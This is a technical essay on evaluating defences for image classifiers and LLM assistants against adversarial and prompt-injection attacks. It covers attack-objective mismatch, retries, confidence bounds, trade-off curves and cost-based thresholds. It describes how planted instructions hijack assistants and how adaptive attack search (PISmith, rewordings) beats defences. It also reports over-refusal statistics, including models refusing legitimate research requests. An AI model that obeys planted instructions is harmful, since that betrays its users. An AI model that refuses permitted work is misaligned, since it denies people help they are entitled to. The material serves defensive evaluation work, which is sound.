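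AutoAttack is fixed in advance, so a defence can do well against it simply by not matching its assumptions. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes one such defence, which doubles the number of labels, so a classifier with a "cat" label also gets a "dummy cat" label. The designers train the classifier to label ordinary cat pictures "cat" and attacked ones "dummy cat". The finished system reports both as "cat".

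An ordinary attack tries to make some other label score higher than the correct one. The easiest way to do this here is to raise the score for "dummy cat", because the training encourages exactly that. Suppose the scores are 2 for "cat", 5 for "dummy cat" and 3 for "dog". The search has achieved its aim, since 5 is more than 2, but the system still answers "cat". To succeed, the attack must satisfy a different condition:

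max(z_cat, z_dummy cat) − highest score of any other label < 0.

In the example this is 5 − 3 = 2, so the attack has not yet succeeded. Yu and colleagues wrote a loss that lowers both cat scores at once, giving more weight to whichever is currently higher.

They tested it on CIFAR-10 with the usual limit of 8. AutoAttack, with 4,900 steps, left the best-known version of the defence 58.6% accurate. The new attack left it 32.0% accurate after 100 steps and 29.5% accurate after 1,000. On average, the new attack beat AutoAttack's final result within three steps. The accuracy of two other versions of the defence dropped from 57.2% to 31.3% and from 50.2% to 39.8%.

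The exact figures are a little uncertain, because a chart in the same paper gives 56.8% and 26.4% for the first version. But the defence clearly does worse against an attack that fits its design, and the gap is large enough to reverse a comparison. It looks much better than Mądry and colleagues' 44.0% when tested with AutoAttack and much worse when tested with the fitted attack, although the two networks differ in other ways too.

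AutoAttack's search was sound in itself but had the wrong objective, and no amount of extra computing would reliably have fixed that. Before running any attack, the evaluator should write down exactly what the whole system has to output for the attacker to win, and check that the search's objective matches it.

### Scoring the result

Anyone can see whether an image classifier has given the wrong label. With other attacks, someone has to judge whether the result counts as a success, and the choice of judge can change the conclusion.

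In model inversion, for example, an attacker with full access to a classifier, such as one that recognises faces, tries to reconstruct what the people in its private training photos look like. The usual method is to take an image generator trained on other people's faces and adjust its input until the classifier classifies its output as the target person with high confidence. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) first changed the attack, then changed the judge that decides whether it succeeded.

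For the attack, they tried different losses and made the initial steps ten times larger. On FaceScrub, a set of celebrity photos, this raised the success rate against a defence called NegLS from 10.5% to 69.2%. NegLS makes the classifier overconfident, which disrupts the gradients that the standard attack uses, so this looks like gradient masking again. The NegLS designers had tested a higher step size and one of the same losses, but never both together. But on CelebA, another set of celebrity photos, the success rate against NegLS rose only from 34.0% to 35.9%.

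Smith and colleagues found that stronger attacks succeeded more often than the standard attack for 25 of the 26 pairings of model and dataset that they tested on their main network design. The stronger attacks also succeeded more often against the undefended model, which affects how much credit a defence deserves. On FaceScrub, the standard attack succeeded 40.1% of the time against a defence called Trap-MID and 82.3% of the time against no defence, an apparent benefit of 42 percentage points. With the stronger attacks, those rates rose to 87.3% and 96.9%, and the benefit shrank to less than 10 points.

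These tests use a second face classifier to check whether a reconstruction shows the right person. Smith and colleagues rescored the images from the standard attack using an adversarially trained classifier for this check.

| Model under attack (FaceScrub) | Usual judge | Adversarially trained judge |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.3% | 46.3% |
| Strong adversarial training | 43.0% | 90.1% |

Both judges score the same images in each row. According to one judge, the undefended model leaks almost twice as much as the other model, and according to the second judge, it leaks about half as much. Both judges are accurate on real photos (96.9% and 93.3%), so their accuracy there doesn't show which one is right here, and Smith and colleagues treat neither as the truth. The harm depends on whether a person would recognise the face, so asking people would be a more direct but slower test.

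A stronger attack can only add to the leakage an evaluator knows about, so it makes sense to report the highest figure across attacks. Changing the judge can move the score either way, and the highest score may simply come from the judge that most often mistakes failed attacks for successes. It is better to report each judge's score separately.

Evaluators of language models have the same problem, since they commonly use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues note that many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. A hostile prompt that fools the target may also fool the judge, which then records a successful attack as a failure. If a defence uses the judge model as its own filter, it will block every answer the judge would have called harmful, so the measured attack success rate will be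 zero even if the model misses some harmful answers.

### How much effort is enough

An evaluator must separate what the attacker may do to the input from how hard the attacker may search. The limit of 8 on the change to each pixel is part of the threat model, while the number of steps and restarts measures effort. Athalye and colleagues object to artificially capping attacks at less than several thousand steps, arguing that a model is no more robust if finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one. They used between 100 and 10,000 steps, as many as each attack needed to converge.

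This applies to an attacker who has a copy of the model, not to one who can only send a limited number of queries to someone else's service.

The common rule is to increase the attack's effort until its success rate stops rising. The rule is sound, but it is easy to stop too early. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports a CIFAR-10 classifier with 57.4% robust accuracy. Increasing the attack to 100 steps lowered this only to 57.2%, which looks like a plateau. An outside evaluator then added 1,000 random restarts and got 52.9% on a sample of 1,000 images. AutoAttack later gave 54.9% on the full test set. These two results are consistent, since a sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about 3 points either way.

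Croce and Hein explain that the number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength because, with a fixed step size, the loss tends to level off after a few steps, often well below the best value other methods reach. So once the curve is flat, the evaluator should change something else, such as the starting points, the loss or the type of attack, and see whether the curve stays flat.

### Retries

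A success rate per attempt can look harmless when the attacker is free to try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 1%, the chance of at least one success in k = 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The chance exceeds 50% at 69 attempts and reaches 95% at 299. Cutting p to 0.1% lowers the chance of success in 100 attempts to about 9.5%, but an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts still has about a 63% chance.

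The assumption of independence matters because a 1% average could also mean that one email in 100 is always vulnerable and the other 99 never are. The rate would then stay at 1% however often the attacker repeated the same attack. Most real systems are probably somewhere between these two cases. But the formula also ignores that attackers learn from their failures. Zhang and colleagues, who studied altered pictures that mislead AI assistants, call their own success rates strict lower bounds because an attacker could test different versions in private and publish only one that works.

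It is safest to measure the effect of retries directly, by giving the attacker up to 100 attempts at each case and reporting the share of cases broken within 1, 10 and 100 attempts. A reported success rate of 1% is close to useless unless it is clear whether it means the share of attempts that succeeded or the share of cases broken.

Defences that use randomness need extra care because they sometimes make mistakes without an attack. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) describes a classifier that adds random noise and can reject an image. If someone submits the same untouched image often enough, the classifier will probably reject it at least once. A test that counts the first failure in a long series as a successful attack would wrongly include this rejection. The researchers kept the noise fixed during each attack in their evaluation. Athalye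 and colleagues used a stricter test for two randomised defences, counting an attack as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong 10 times out of 10. Accuracy still fell below 10% for one defence and to zero for the other.

The right count depends on the threat model. Someone trying to get past a face-recognition lock needs to succeed only once. A car sees a road sign in many frames, so one wrong frame may not matter. In either case, the evaluator can run the same number of tries on unaltered inputs and see how many the system gets wrong anyway.

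### When no attack succeeds

Suppose an evaluator tries 100 attacks and none succeeds. The measured rate is 0%, but the true rate for that attack could be higher. If it is p, the chance of 100 failures in a row is (1 − p)^100. Setting this to 5%, the usual cut-off, gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%.

If the true success rate were above 3%, 100 attacks would all fail less than one time in 20. An evaluator who sees no successes in 100 attacks can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3%. (Some statistical software gives 3.6% because it splits the 5% chance of error between the two ends of the interval.) After n attacks without a success, the upper limit is about 3/n, so the evaluator would need about 3,000 failed attacks in a row to support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%.

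An attack success rate of 3% matters a great deal if the attacker can retry. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A system can therefore block all 100 attacks in a test and still be one that almost any persistent attacker could break.

The same calculation applies to Anthropic's result for Claude Opus 5, in which prompt injection succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios are a fair sample of the ones that matter, the upper limit on the success rate is about 2.3%. Results above zero also have a margin of error. The email assistant obeyed 40 of 100 planted instructions, but its true rate could be between roughly 30% and 50%, so a rival product that obeyed 35 of 100 would not clearly be safer.

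These intervals assume independent tests. An evaluator learns much less from a hundred rewordings of one hostile instruction, all planted in the same email, than from one instruction in each of a hundred different emails. With the rewordings, the real margin of error is wider than the formula gives.

The interval also accounts only for sampling error in the results of the attack that the evaluator ran. Running the static AgentDojo attack on GPT-5 Mini in more cases would have narrowed the interval around zero without bringing it closer to the 75% success rate that the adaptive search achieved.

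## How to measure what a defence costs

Measuring how much a defence reduces a system's performance requires running the same system without it. Some papers on robust image classifiers leave that run out, so readers can't tell whether a defended system does badly because of the defence or because it was never very good.

### Lost accuracy and unfinished tasks

For an image classifier, the simplest measure is the drop in accuracy on ordinary pictures. For an assistant, evaluators usually count finished tasks instead. Suppose the email assistant finishes 90 of 100 ordinary tasks, and 84 after its maker adds a filter. The filter seems to lower the completion rate by 6 percentage points, but if the evaluator used a different 100 tasks for each run, the margin of error on that difference is about 9 points either way.

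Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the margin of error, because only tasks whose outcome changes contribute to it. If 8 tasks succeeded only without the filter and 2 succeeded only with it, the margin shrinks to about 6 percentage points. Detecting a loss of two or three points takes several hundred tasks.

Evaluators also measure utility under attack, the share of tasks the assistant finishes when they contain planted instructions. This catches defences that stop the assistant from working. The figure can mislead, because an assistant can finish a task and also obey the attacker. Suppose the undefended assistant finishes 80 of 100 such tasks, but in 30 of those 80 it also forwards private mail to the attacker. Its utility under attack is 80%, but it finished only 50 tasks without obeying the attacker. It is therefore worth reporting the share of cases in which the assistant finishes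 the task and the attack fails.

### Legitimate requests refused

Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to "kill" a Python process, which just means stopping a program. Developers who train a model to refuse more harmful requests often make it refuse more of these as well. The usual measure is

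over-refusal rate = harmless requests refused / harmless requests sent.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as a refusal. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), a program compares the start of each reply with a list of stock refusals and counts any close match as a refusal. This takes little compute, but it can miss refusals in unusual words or another language. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) had to add French and German word lists to an existing detector that worked only in English.

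A second language model can also judge the replies, as in *aiXamine* (2025). The judge has to look for refusals rather than harmful text. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that a safety classifier will correctly label a needless refusal as safe, and so miss the problem.

Many replies are neither a full answer nor a refusal. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biology research prompts at several levels of risk. The overall refusal rate was 30.2% when only direct and indirect refusals counted, and 47.3% when partial answers and failures to respond counted too. Refusing may have been right for some of the riskier prompts, but three models also refused more than half of the prompts written as legitimate research requests. One of them, GPT-5.5, refused legitimate requests more often than borderline ones (57.9% compared with 51.9%).

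### Why the test needs hard benign cases

A filter is much more likely to wrongly block a harmless request that shares words or topics with attacks. Almost any filter will let through a request for a pancake recipe, so a test that includes only requests like that can make a defence seem to block nothing harmless.

Researchers have built sets of prompts to measure how often models refuse harmless requests. XSTest has 250 handwritten prompts that sound dangerous but aren't, and its results suggested that models refused them mainly because of particular words. *OR-Bench* (2024) has 80,000 such prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000. It also includes 600 toxic prompts, because a model that answered everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

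A set can also become too easy to be very useful. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six commercial models on prompts from ten public sets and reports that the classic over-refusal sets are close to saturated, meaning the models now refuse very few of their prompts. A system that does well on one of these sets may still refuse harder requests, so evaluators need harder prompts too. Jordan also recorded blocks by the providers' safety classifiers separately from the models' own refusals. When testing a whole system, evaluators should count both, because the user gets no answer either way.

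The instructions a company gives its model also affect how often it refuses. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* found that small models refused more often when their prompt placed them in a criminal-law setting. Even claiming legal authority made refusals more likely. An evaluator should therefore test the system with the instructions it will have when deployed.

Even a low rate of false alarms can affect many people, because honest requests usually far outnumber attacks. Suppose an assistant receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks, and its filter blocks 90% of the attacks and 1% of the honest requests. The filter will block 90 attacks and 999 honest requests, so about 92% of the requests it blocks will be honest.

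### Delay and computation

Some defences slow the system down or need more computation. MELON, for example, runs the assistant a second time, which roughly doubles the computation. A filter that uses a language model to check each reply needs at least one extra model call, and the user can't safely see the reply until the check is done. Evaluators can measure this overhead by timing the system with and without the defence on the same requests and hardware. They should report the slowest replies as well as the average, since a check that runs only on suspicious requests may barely change the average.

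A defence can take very little computation and still make the model less useful. DefensiveTokens puts five specially trained tokens (the small units in which a model reads text) before the input. This adds almost no delay, but it can make the model leave out text that the user needs.

### When a defended model leaves text out

Suppose a user asks an assistant to translate some product reviews into Spanish, and one review contains an instruction to ignore the others and call the product terrible. A correct translation includes that sentence because it is part of the text. If the assistant drops it, the attack fails and the rest of the translation still reads well. *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026) points out that the missing sentence is easy to overlook.

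*Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) introduces SecFid, a test to detect such omissions. The paper separates three things a model can do with a planted instruction: execute it, process it as data, or ignore it. An ordinary attack success rate does not distinguish between the last two.

Only a carefully chosen instruction will show whether a model processes planted instructions as data or ignores them. In one example, the user asks for a list of the universities in a passage that mentions the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the University of Iowa. If the attacker plants an order to reply with a particular word, both kinds of model list the same two universities. Hermon and colleagues instead planted a question asking which state Stanford University is in. A model that executes the instruction answers "California", a model that processes it as data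 adds Stanford to the list, and a model that ignores it lists only the original two.

SecFid has 1,168 examples of this kind, covering listing, counting, translation and editing. Each planted question has a distinctive answer, so a program can detect whether the model answered it. In about two-thirds of the examples, the question comes with wording typical of attacks, such as a claim that the original task is already finished. For translation and editing, software checks whether the output is closer to a version with the planted text or one without it. On 99 translations that a person also labelled, the software's labels matched the person's 89.9% of the time.

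The two scores are

security = 1 − share executed,
fidelity = 1 − share ignored.

Hermon and colleagues tested 48 configurations, made up of 15 models with various reasoning settings and four defences. None scored very high on both fidelity and security. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest fidelity, 96.5%, but its security was only 47.8%. SecAlign, which trains a model to prefer answers that follow the user's instruction over answers that follow the planted one, reached 99.3% security on two Llama models, but their fidelity was 71.0% and 73.9%.

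| Model and defence | Security | Fidelity | Processed as data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, no defence | 47.8% | 96.5% | 57.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, SecAlign | 99.3% | 71.0% | 70.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no defence | 50.9% | 92.3% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SecAlign | 99.3% | 73.9% | 67.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DefensiveTokens | 98.1% | 46.3% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | 94.9% | 84.6% | 75.2% |

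SecAlign and DefensiveTokens look almost equally good on security, but they change the model's behaviour in different ways. The undefended Llama 3.1 8B executed the planted question in 574 examples. With SecAlign, it processed the question as data in 54.0% of those examples and ignored it in 36.6%. With DefensiveTokens, it processed the question as data in 26.8% and ignored it in 60.3%.

The damage is easier to see in the other 594 examples, because the undefended model did not execute the question in any of them. Subtracting the counts that Hermon and colleagues report shows that the model ignored the question in about 95 of these examples with SecAlign and about 281 with DefensiveTokens, compared with at most 90 when undefended. So on this model, SecAlign mostly turned hijacks into correct answers or omissions, while DefensiveTokens also made the model drop a lot of text that it had previously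 kept.

The fidelity score overstates how well undefended models perform, because it counts every output that didn't ignore the planted text, including those in which the model obeyed the attacker and never did the user's task. SecAlign lowered the fidelity of Llama 3.3 70B by 25.5 points, but it raised the share of questions processed as data from 57.1% to 70.1%. The reported rates also put bounds on a stricter measure, the share that the model processed without also executing, which was at most 47.8% without the defence and at least 69.4% with it. By that measure, SecAlign made the model considerably better at these tasks when they contained planted text.

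Results also vary widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. With SecAlign, Llama 3.1 8B ignored the planted text in 12.1% of the counting examples and 53.5% of the editing examples. Across all configurations, models ignored 10.7% of plain questions but up to 29.6% of questions worded like attacks. The fidelity scores therefore probably overstate how much text a defence would make a model ignore in ordinary documents, where such wording is rare.

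In a further 252 scenarios in which an assistant used software tools, Llama 3.3 70B's fidelity was 44.0% without a defence and 31.7% with SecAlign, so the defence lowered it by about 12 points.

Some of the loss of fidelity seems avoidable. Hermon and colleagues trained the SecAlign version of Llama 3.1 8B further, teaching it to prefer processing to ignoring, and ignoring to executing. On editing, which they left out of the training, the share ignored fell from 53.5% to 16.8%, while the share executed stayed below 1%. Setting reasoning to high raised security by an average of 12.6 points over the same models' baselines and lowered fidelity by only 0.9, though it required more computation.

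The study's main limitation is that its planted questions were fixed, not adaptive. SecAlign's 99.3% security therefore doesn't predict how well it would resist adaptive attacks like the ones Nasr and colleagues used to break it. The study also doesn't show how adaptive attacks would affect fidelity. Even with perfect measurements, the better defence for a particular job would depend on whether a hijack or a missing sentence does more harm there.

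### Costs over a whole conversation

People usually send an assistant several messages, and a defence can interrupt them at any point. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures whole sessions, separately for attackers and honest users. An attacker's session counts as a failed attack only if none of its messages succeeds, and an honest user's session counts as complete only if the defence blocks none of its messages.

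Small error rates add up over a session, just as an attacker's chances add up over retries. If a defence wrongly blocks 2.2% of messages and the errors are independent, about 36% of users who send 20 messages will have at least one wrongly blocked.

The attack data come from Gandalf, an online game in which players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password. In late 2024, Pfister and colleagues collected about 280,000 prompts from players. They randomly assigned the players to different models and chatbot setups, and randomised the order of the middle levels. To represent honest users, they used 1,000 ordinary chatbot prompts and wrote 60 borderline ones, such as a request for advice on protecting a password. They did not count a block as a mistake if the undefended model also refused the prompt, or if the prompt had accidentally led a model to reveal the password.

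The table gives their results for a general chatbot running on GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | Attackers who failed | Ordinary prompts blocked | Borderline prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short instruction to keep the password secret | 38% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Short instruction and word filter | 66% | 2.4% | 23.7% |
| Short instruction and language-model checker | 56% | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| Long, detailed instruction | 88% | 0.1% | 11.9% |
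| Long instruction, word filter and checker | 100% | 2.2% | 32.2% |

The long instruction blocks almost no ordinary prompts, but it blocks about one borderline prompt in eight. The word filter does badly on borderline prompts because it blocks any message containing "password" or "secret". These rates are uncertain because there were so few borderline prompts, and the true rate for the combined defence could be anywhere from about 21% to 46%. A company would need to know how often its own users send borderline prompts. If 10% of messages were borderline, the combined defence would block about 5% of all honest messages.

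The figures for attackers are less certain than they look. A player who got bored and left counts as a failed attacker. Only players who had beaten the three middle defences reached the combined one, so the last row covers a different group of players from the other rows. Pfister and colleagues also warn that they put more work into the long instruction than into the checker, so the results should not be used to rank types of defence.

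A defence can make replies worse without blocking any requests. When Pfister and colleagues compared replies to the same harmless prompts, the long instruction made the replies noticeably shorter and changed their content, while the short one had a smaller effect. Counting refusals would have missed these changes. A shorter reply isn't necessarily worse, so this result only hints at lower quality. Asking people which reply they preferred would test quality more directly.

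To choose between defences, Pfister and colleagues combine the two measurements into one score:

V = (1 − λ)Q + λR.

Here Q is the share of attackers who fail, R is the share of user sessions without a block, and λ is the weight a developer gives to users. The tests covered every possible way of combining the word filter, the checker and the long instruction, using difficult attacks and the borderline prompts. Blocking a message whenever any of the three flagged it gave Q = 0.84 and R = 0.62, for a score of 0.73 at equal weights. The best rule scored 0.76. It ignored the word filter and blocked a message if either the checker or the long instruction flagged it.

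They also found that players beat fewer levels when the chatbot had a narrower job. On GPT-4o-mini, players beat an average of 1.50 levels against the general chatbot and 1.12 against one that could discuss only wizards. However, they ran the honest prompts only on the general chatbot, so they did not measure how the restriction affected honest users.

All the authors work for Lakera, a security vendor, and so have a commercial interest in the layered and adaptive defences they recommend. They have published their data, so others can check the analysis. The models they tested are now old, and the exact rates may not carry over to newer ones.

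One of the adaptive defences ends a session after a set number of suspicious messages. With a limit of three, the combined defence would have stopped 75% of the attacks that had got past all the separate defences. How many honest users it would lock out depends heavily on what they talk about. At the rates in the table, and assuming independent errors, the limit would lock out about 1% of people who send 20 ordinary messages and about 98% of people who send 20 borderline ones. It could therefore be a reasonable choice for a recipe assistant but a terrible one for an IT help desk.

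## How to draw a trade-off curve and compare defences on it

Developers can make most defences stricter or looser. Suppose the email assistant has a filter that scores each message for suspicion. The developer could block everything that scores above 0.9, or lower the threshold to 0.5 and block more attacks along with more legitimate mail. A single attack success rate and utility figure describe only one setting. Another defence may have a lower attack success rate only because it was tested at a stricter setting, so a fair comparison needs results from a range of settings for each defence.

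### Building the curve

The evaluator varies the strength setting, which is whatever quantity makes the defence stricter or looser, and measures both attack success and utility at each value. The results go on a chart with utility on the horizontal axis and attack success on the vertical axis, so the lower right is best. (Some papers plot the share of attacks defeated instead, which makes the upper right best.)

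The strength setting is the threshold for a filter and epsilon (ε) for differential privacy, where a smaller epsilon is stricter. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, 2025) describes a common method that adds random noise of scale Δf/ε to an answer, where Δf is the most that one person's record could change it. A count of patients changes by at most 1 when someone joins or leaves the data, so ε = 1 gives a noise scale of 1 and ε = 0.1 gives a scale of 10.

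*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) describes a defence against prompt injection with adjustable strength. Russinovich compared a language model's internal activity when it followed a planted instruction with its activity when it didn't, and took the average difference. Whenever the model reads an email or web page fetched by a tool, CounterSteer subtracts a multiple of that difference from the model's activity. A larger multiple stops more hijacks but interferes more with ordinary reading.

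The evaluator first fixes the threat model, the test cases and the number of attempts the attacker gets. At each setting of the defence, the evaluator runs the ordinary tasks and a fresh adaptive attack. An attack designed for the loosest setting may fail at a stricter one only because nobody adjusted it. It also helps to try every successful attack at all the other settings and record the highest success rate at each, since a real attacker could also try them all.

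The strict end of the curve is the easiest part to get wrong. *PISmith* trains a language model to write hostile prompts by rewarding the ones that work. Against a strong defence, nearly all the early prompts fail, so a model trained with a standard method keeps writing prompts like the few that succeeded and stops trying new ones. Against a version of SecAlign, the standard method's success rate stayed near zero, while the rate for PISmith's improved method kept rising. An evaluator who used the standard method would have plotted the attack success rate for that defence far too low.

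The settings also need to be close enough together to show where the curve is steep. In one of Russinovich's tests, lowering CounterSteer's effective strength by a fifth raised the number of successful attacks from 5 to 31 out of 52. A very weak version allowed more successful attacks than no defence (48 compared with 42), though with so few cases the difference could be chance.

Each point needs error bars on both axes. On gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, Russinovich tested CounterSteer at five strengths from 3.0 to 8.06, and attack success fell from 31.1% to 8.5% of 177 cases. The 95% intervals for those two rates are 24.7% to 38.2% and 5.2% to 13.5%, so the overall fall is clear. But he measured utility on only 55 ordinary tasks, and some neighbouring settings differ by just one task, or about two percentage points. He used the same fixed attacks at every strength, so the results show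 how well each strength stops known attacks. An attacker who adapted to each strength would probably do better.

### Dominance and the frontier

One point dominates another if it is at least as good on both measurements and better on one. The Pareto frontier is the set of points that no other available point dominates. In the CounterSteer results, a strength of 5.5 dominates a strength of 4.12, because utility was the same at both and attack success was 14.7% at 5.5 but 24.9% at 4.12.

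The following numbers are invented. They describe two defences, A and B, each tested at three settings.

| Setting | Attack success | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| A, loosest | 60% | 95% |
| A, middle | 30% | 88% |
| A, strictest | 10% | 70% |
| B, loosest | 50% | 90% |
| B, middle | 35% | 86% |
| B, strictest | 20% | 80% |

A's middle setting dominates B's, with lower attack success (30% compared with 35%) and higher utility (88% compared with 86%), so anyone who could use A would have no reason to run B at its middle setting. With real measurements, though, an evaluator would need about 670 attacks on each defence just to reduce the margin of error on that difference in attack success to five percentage points.

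No setting in the table dominates any of the other five, so they form the frontier. The frontier includes settings of both defences because their curves cross, and neither is better everywhere.

The company could also mix two settings by choosing between them at random for each request. Suppose it handles 2/7 of requests with A's loosest setting and 5/7 with A's middle one. Then

utility = 2/7 × 95% + 5/7 × 88% = 90%,
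attack success = 2/7 × 60% + 5/7 × 30% ≈ 38.6%.

No single setting of A beats B's loosest setting, but this mixture has the same utility as B's loosest setting and lowers the attack success rate from 50% to 38.6%.

B's strictest setting passes the same test. An equal mixture of A's middle and strictest settings has the same 20% attack success, but its utility is 79%, compared with 80% for B's strictest setting. That setting therefore stays on the frontier, but the evaluator would need thousands of attacks at each setting to be confident of so small an advantage.

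On the chart, mixtures of two settings form the straight line between their points. The best results available with mixing lie along a string stretched tight under all the points. In *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, Provost and Fawcett use the equivalent boundary, called the convex hull, to compare classifiers for tasks such as fraud detection. They prove that choosing randomly between two classifiers can reach any point on the line between them, and that a classifier off the hull is never the best choice, whatever weight each kind of mistake is given.

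Refusing requests at random is also a mixture of two options: running the system without a defence and switching it off. The evaluator can draw the line between those two points without further testing. A defence whose point lies above the line does worse than random refusal.

### Why mixing fails against retries

Mixing works only if the attacker can't keep trying until the system happens to use the looser setting. Suppose each attack always has the same result at a given setting, and any attack that beats A's middle setting also beats its loosest. Then 30% of attacks beat both settings, and another 30% beat only the loosest.

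If the company chooses the setting afresh for every attempt, an attacker with one of these second attacks has a 2/7 chance each time. Overall attack success is then

30% + 30% × (1 − (5/7)^k)

after k attempts. It is 38.6% for one attempt, 49.1% for three and 52.2% for four, and it approaches 60% as the attempts continue. The mixture's utility is still 90%. B's loosest setting also has 90% utility, and if its results are fixed in the same way its attack success stays at 50%. Against an attacker who can try four times, B's loosest setting is therefore back on the frontier.

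The company could assign each account permanently to one setting, but an attacker could open more accounts. If the company instead chose the setting based on the text of the message, an attacker might get a different setting by changing a word.

An attack often works on some attempts and fails on others at the same setting. Retries can therefore raise every point on the chart, so the label on the vertical axis has to include the number of attempts allowed. Russinovich tested attacks that change a detail of a legitimate action, such as the recipient of an email, using 24 wordings for each of 18 cases. Against CounterSteer, 30.3% of attempts succeeded, and at least one wording worked in 13 of the 18 cases (72%). Against spotlighting, which marks untrusted text, 59.5% of attempts succeeded, and at least one wording worked in every case. CounterSteer looks about twice as good per attempt, but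 its relative advantage is much smaller if the attacker can try every wording.

### Choosing an operating point by cost

A company can run only one operating point, or one mixture, and the frontier doesn't say which. The choice depends on how common attacks are and how much damage they do. Let π be the share of requests that are attacks, s the attack success rate and u the utility. If a successful attack costs C_attack and a failed ordinary task costs C_fail, the expected cost per request is

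π · s · C_attack + (1 − π) · (1 − u) · C_fail.

Provost and Fawcett use the same formula, with missed frauds in place of successful attacks and false alarms in place of failed tasks.

Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attack. The table gives the expected loss per 1,000 requests for each invented defence, measured in failed ordinary tasks.

| Setting | If an attack costs 500 failed tasks | If an attack costs 2,000 failed tasks |
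|---|---|---|
| A, loosest | 350 | 1,250 |
| A, middle | 270 | 720 |
| A, strictest | 350 | 500 |
| B, loosest | 350 | 1,100 |
| B, middle | 315 | 840 |
| B, strictest | 300 | 600 |

In the first column, a successful attack is as harmful as 500 failed tasks. At A's middle setting, the one attack does as much harm on average as 30% × 500 = 150 failed tasks, and the 999 ordinary requests add 12% × 999 ≈ 120 failed tasks. This setting has the lowest total harm. If a successful attack is as harmful as 2,000 failed tasks, A's strictest setting has the lowest total.

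The same calculation gives an exchange rate between the two measurements. Loosening a defence is worth it only if attack success rises by less than

(1 − π) · C_fail / (π · C_attack)

points for each point of utility gained. This is about 2 when an attack costs 500 failed tasks. Moving from A's strictest setting to its middle one gains 18 points of utility and adds 20 points of attack success, so it is worth doing. Moving on to the loosest gains only 7 points of utility and adds 30 of attack success, so it isn't. When an attack costs 2,000 failed tasks, the limit drops to about 0.5 and even the first move is a mistake.

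Companies rarely know these costs precisely, so Provost and Fawcett recommend checking a range. In the example, A's middle setting is cheapest whenever a successful attack costs as much as about 233 to 799 failed tasks. A company that puts the cost between 300 and 700 can choose that setting without a better estimate. B's strictest setting is cheapest from about 800 to 1,000, but at 900 it saves the equivalent of only about 10 failed tasks out of 390. Above roughly 7,000, switching the assistant off is cheaper than running it with either defence.

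The formula treats the number of attacks as fixed. A company that expects more attacks when its system is easier to beat should use a higher value of π for the looser settings. Expected cost is also an average, so a setting can have the lowest expected cost and still risk a loss large enough to ruin the company. In that case, a firm limit on attack success may make more sense than minimising expected cost.

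### When to drop a suspicious passage

The same reasoning can decide what to do with a single passage. Suppose the assistant finds a sentence in an email that might be a planted instruction, and p is the probability that it is hostile. If the assistant processes the sentence, the expected cost is p · C_sec, where C_sec is the cost of letting a hostile passage through. If it drops the sentence, the expected cost is (1 − p) · C_fid, where C_fid is the cost of losing text the user needed. Dropping is cheaper when

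p · C_sec > (1 − p) · C_fid,

which rearranges to

p > C_fid / (C_fid + C_sec).

In the paper that introduced SecFid, Hermon and colleagues derive this threshold to explain why no fixed filter suits every deployment. If losing text does nine times as much harm as letting a hostile passage through, as it might in a translation service, the assistant should drop only passages that are more than 90% likely to be hostile. If letting one through does 500 times as much harm as losing text, the threshold is 1/501, or about 0.2%.

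C_sec depends on how well the model itself resists attack. Suppose a hijack is 2,000 times as bad as lost text. If the model obeyed every hostile passage, C_sec would be 2,000 and the threshold for dropping a passage would be about 0.05%. If one passage in 1,000 (0.1%) were hostile, the assistant should then drop even a passage that shows no sign of being hostile or harmless. If the model obeyed only 30% of hostile passages, C_sec would be 600 and the threshold would rise to about 0.17%, so the assistant should keep that passage.

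A filter's score usually can't be used directly as p, because many developers train filters on data with a much larger share of attacks than real traffic contains. Suppose half the training examples were hostile and the scores were accurate for that mixture. In traffic where one passage in 1,000 is hostile, a score of 90% would mean a real probability of about 0.9%, and the 0.2% threshold would correspond to a score of about 0.67. This conversion assumes that hostile passages look like those in training, but an adaptive attacker will try to write ones that look different.

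Hermon and colleagues note that the calculation allows only two choices. A better system might keep the passage as text but stop it from triggering any action, which would avoid much of the dilemma.

### How comparisons mislead

Papers sometimes call a scatter of single points a frontier. Hermon and colleagues' main chart plots security against fidelity for a range of models and defences, with one point for each. Many of the points represent different models, so a developer can't move from one to the next by adjusting a setting. SecAlign's single point doesn't show whether a lighter version of SecAlign would preserve much more text for a small loss of security.

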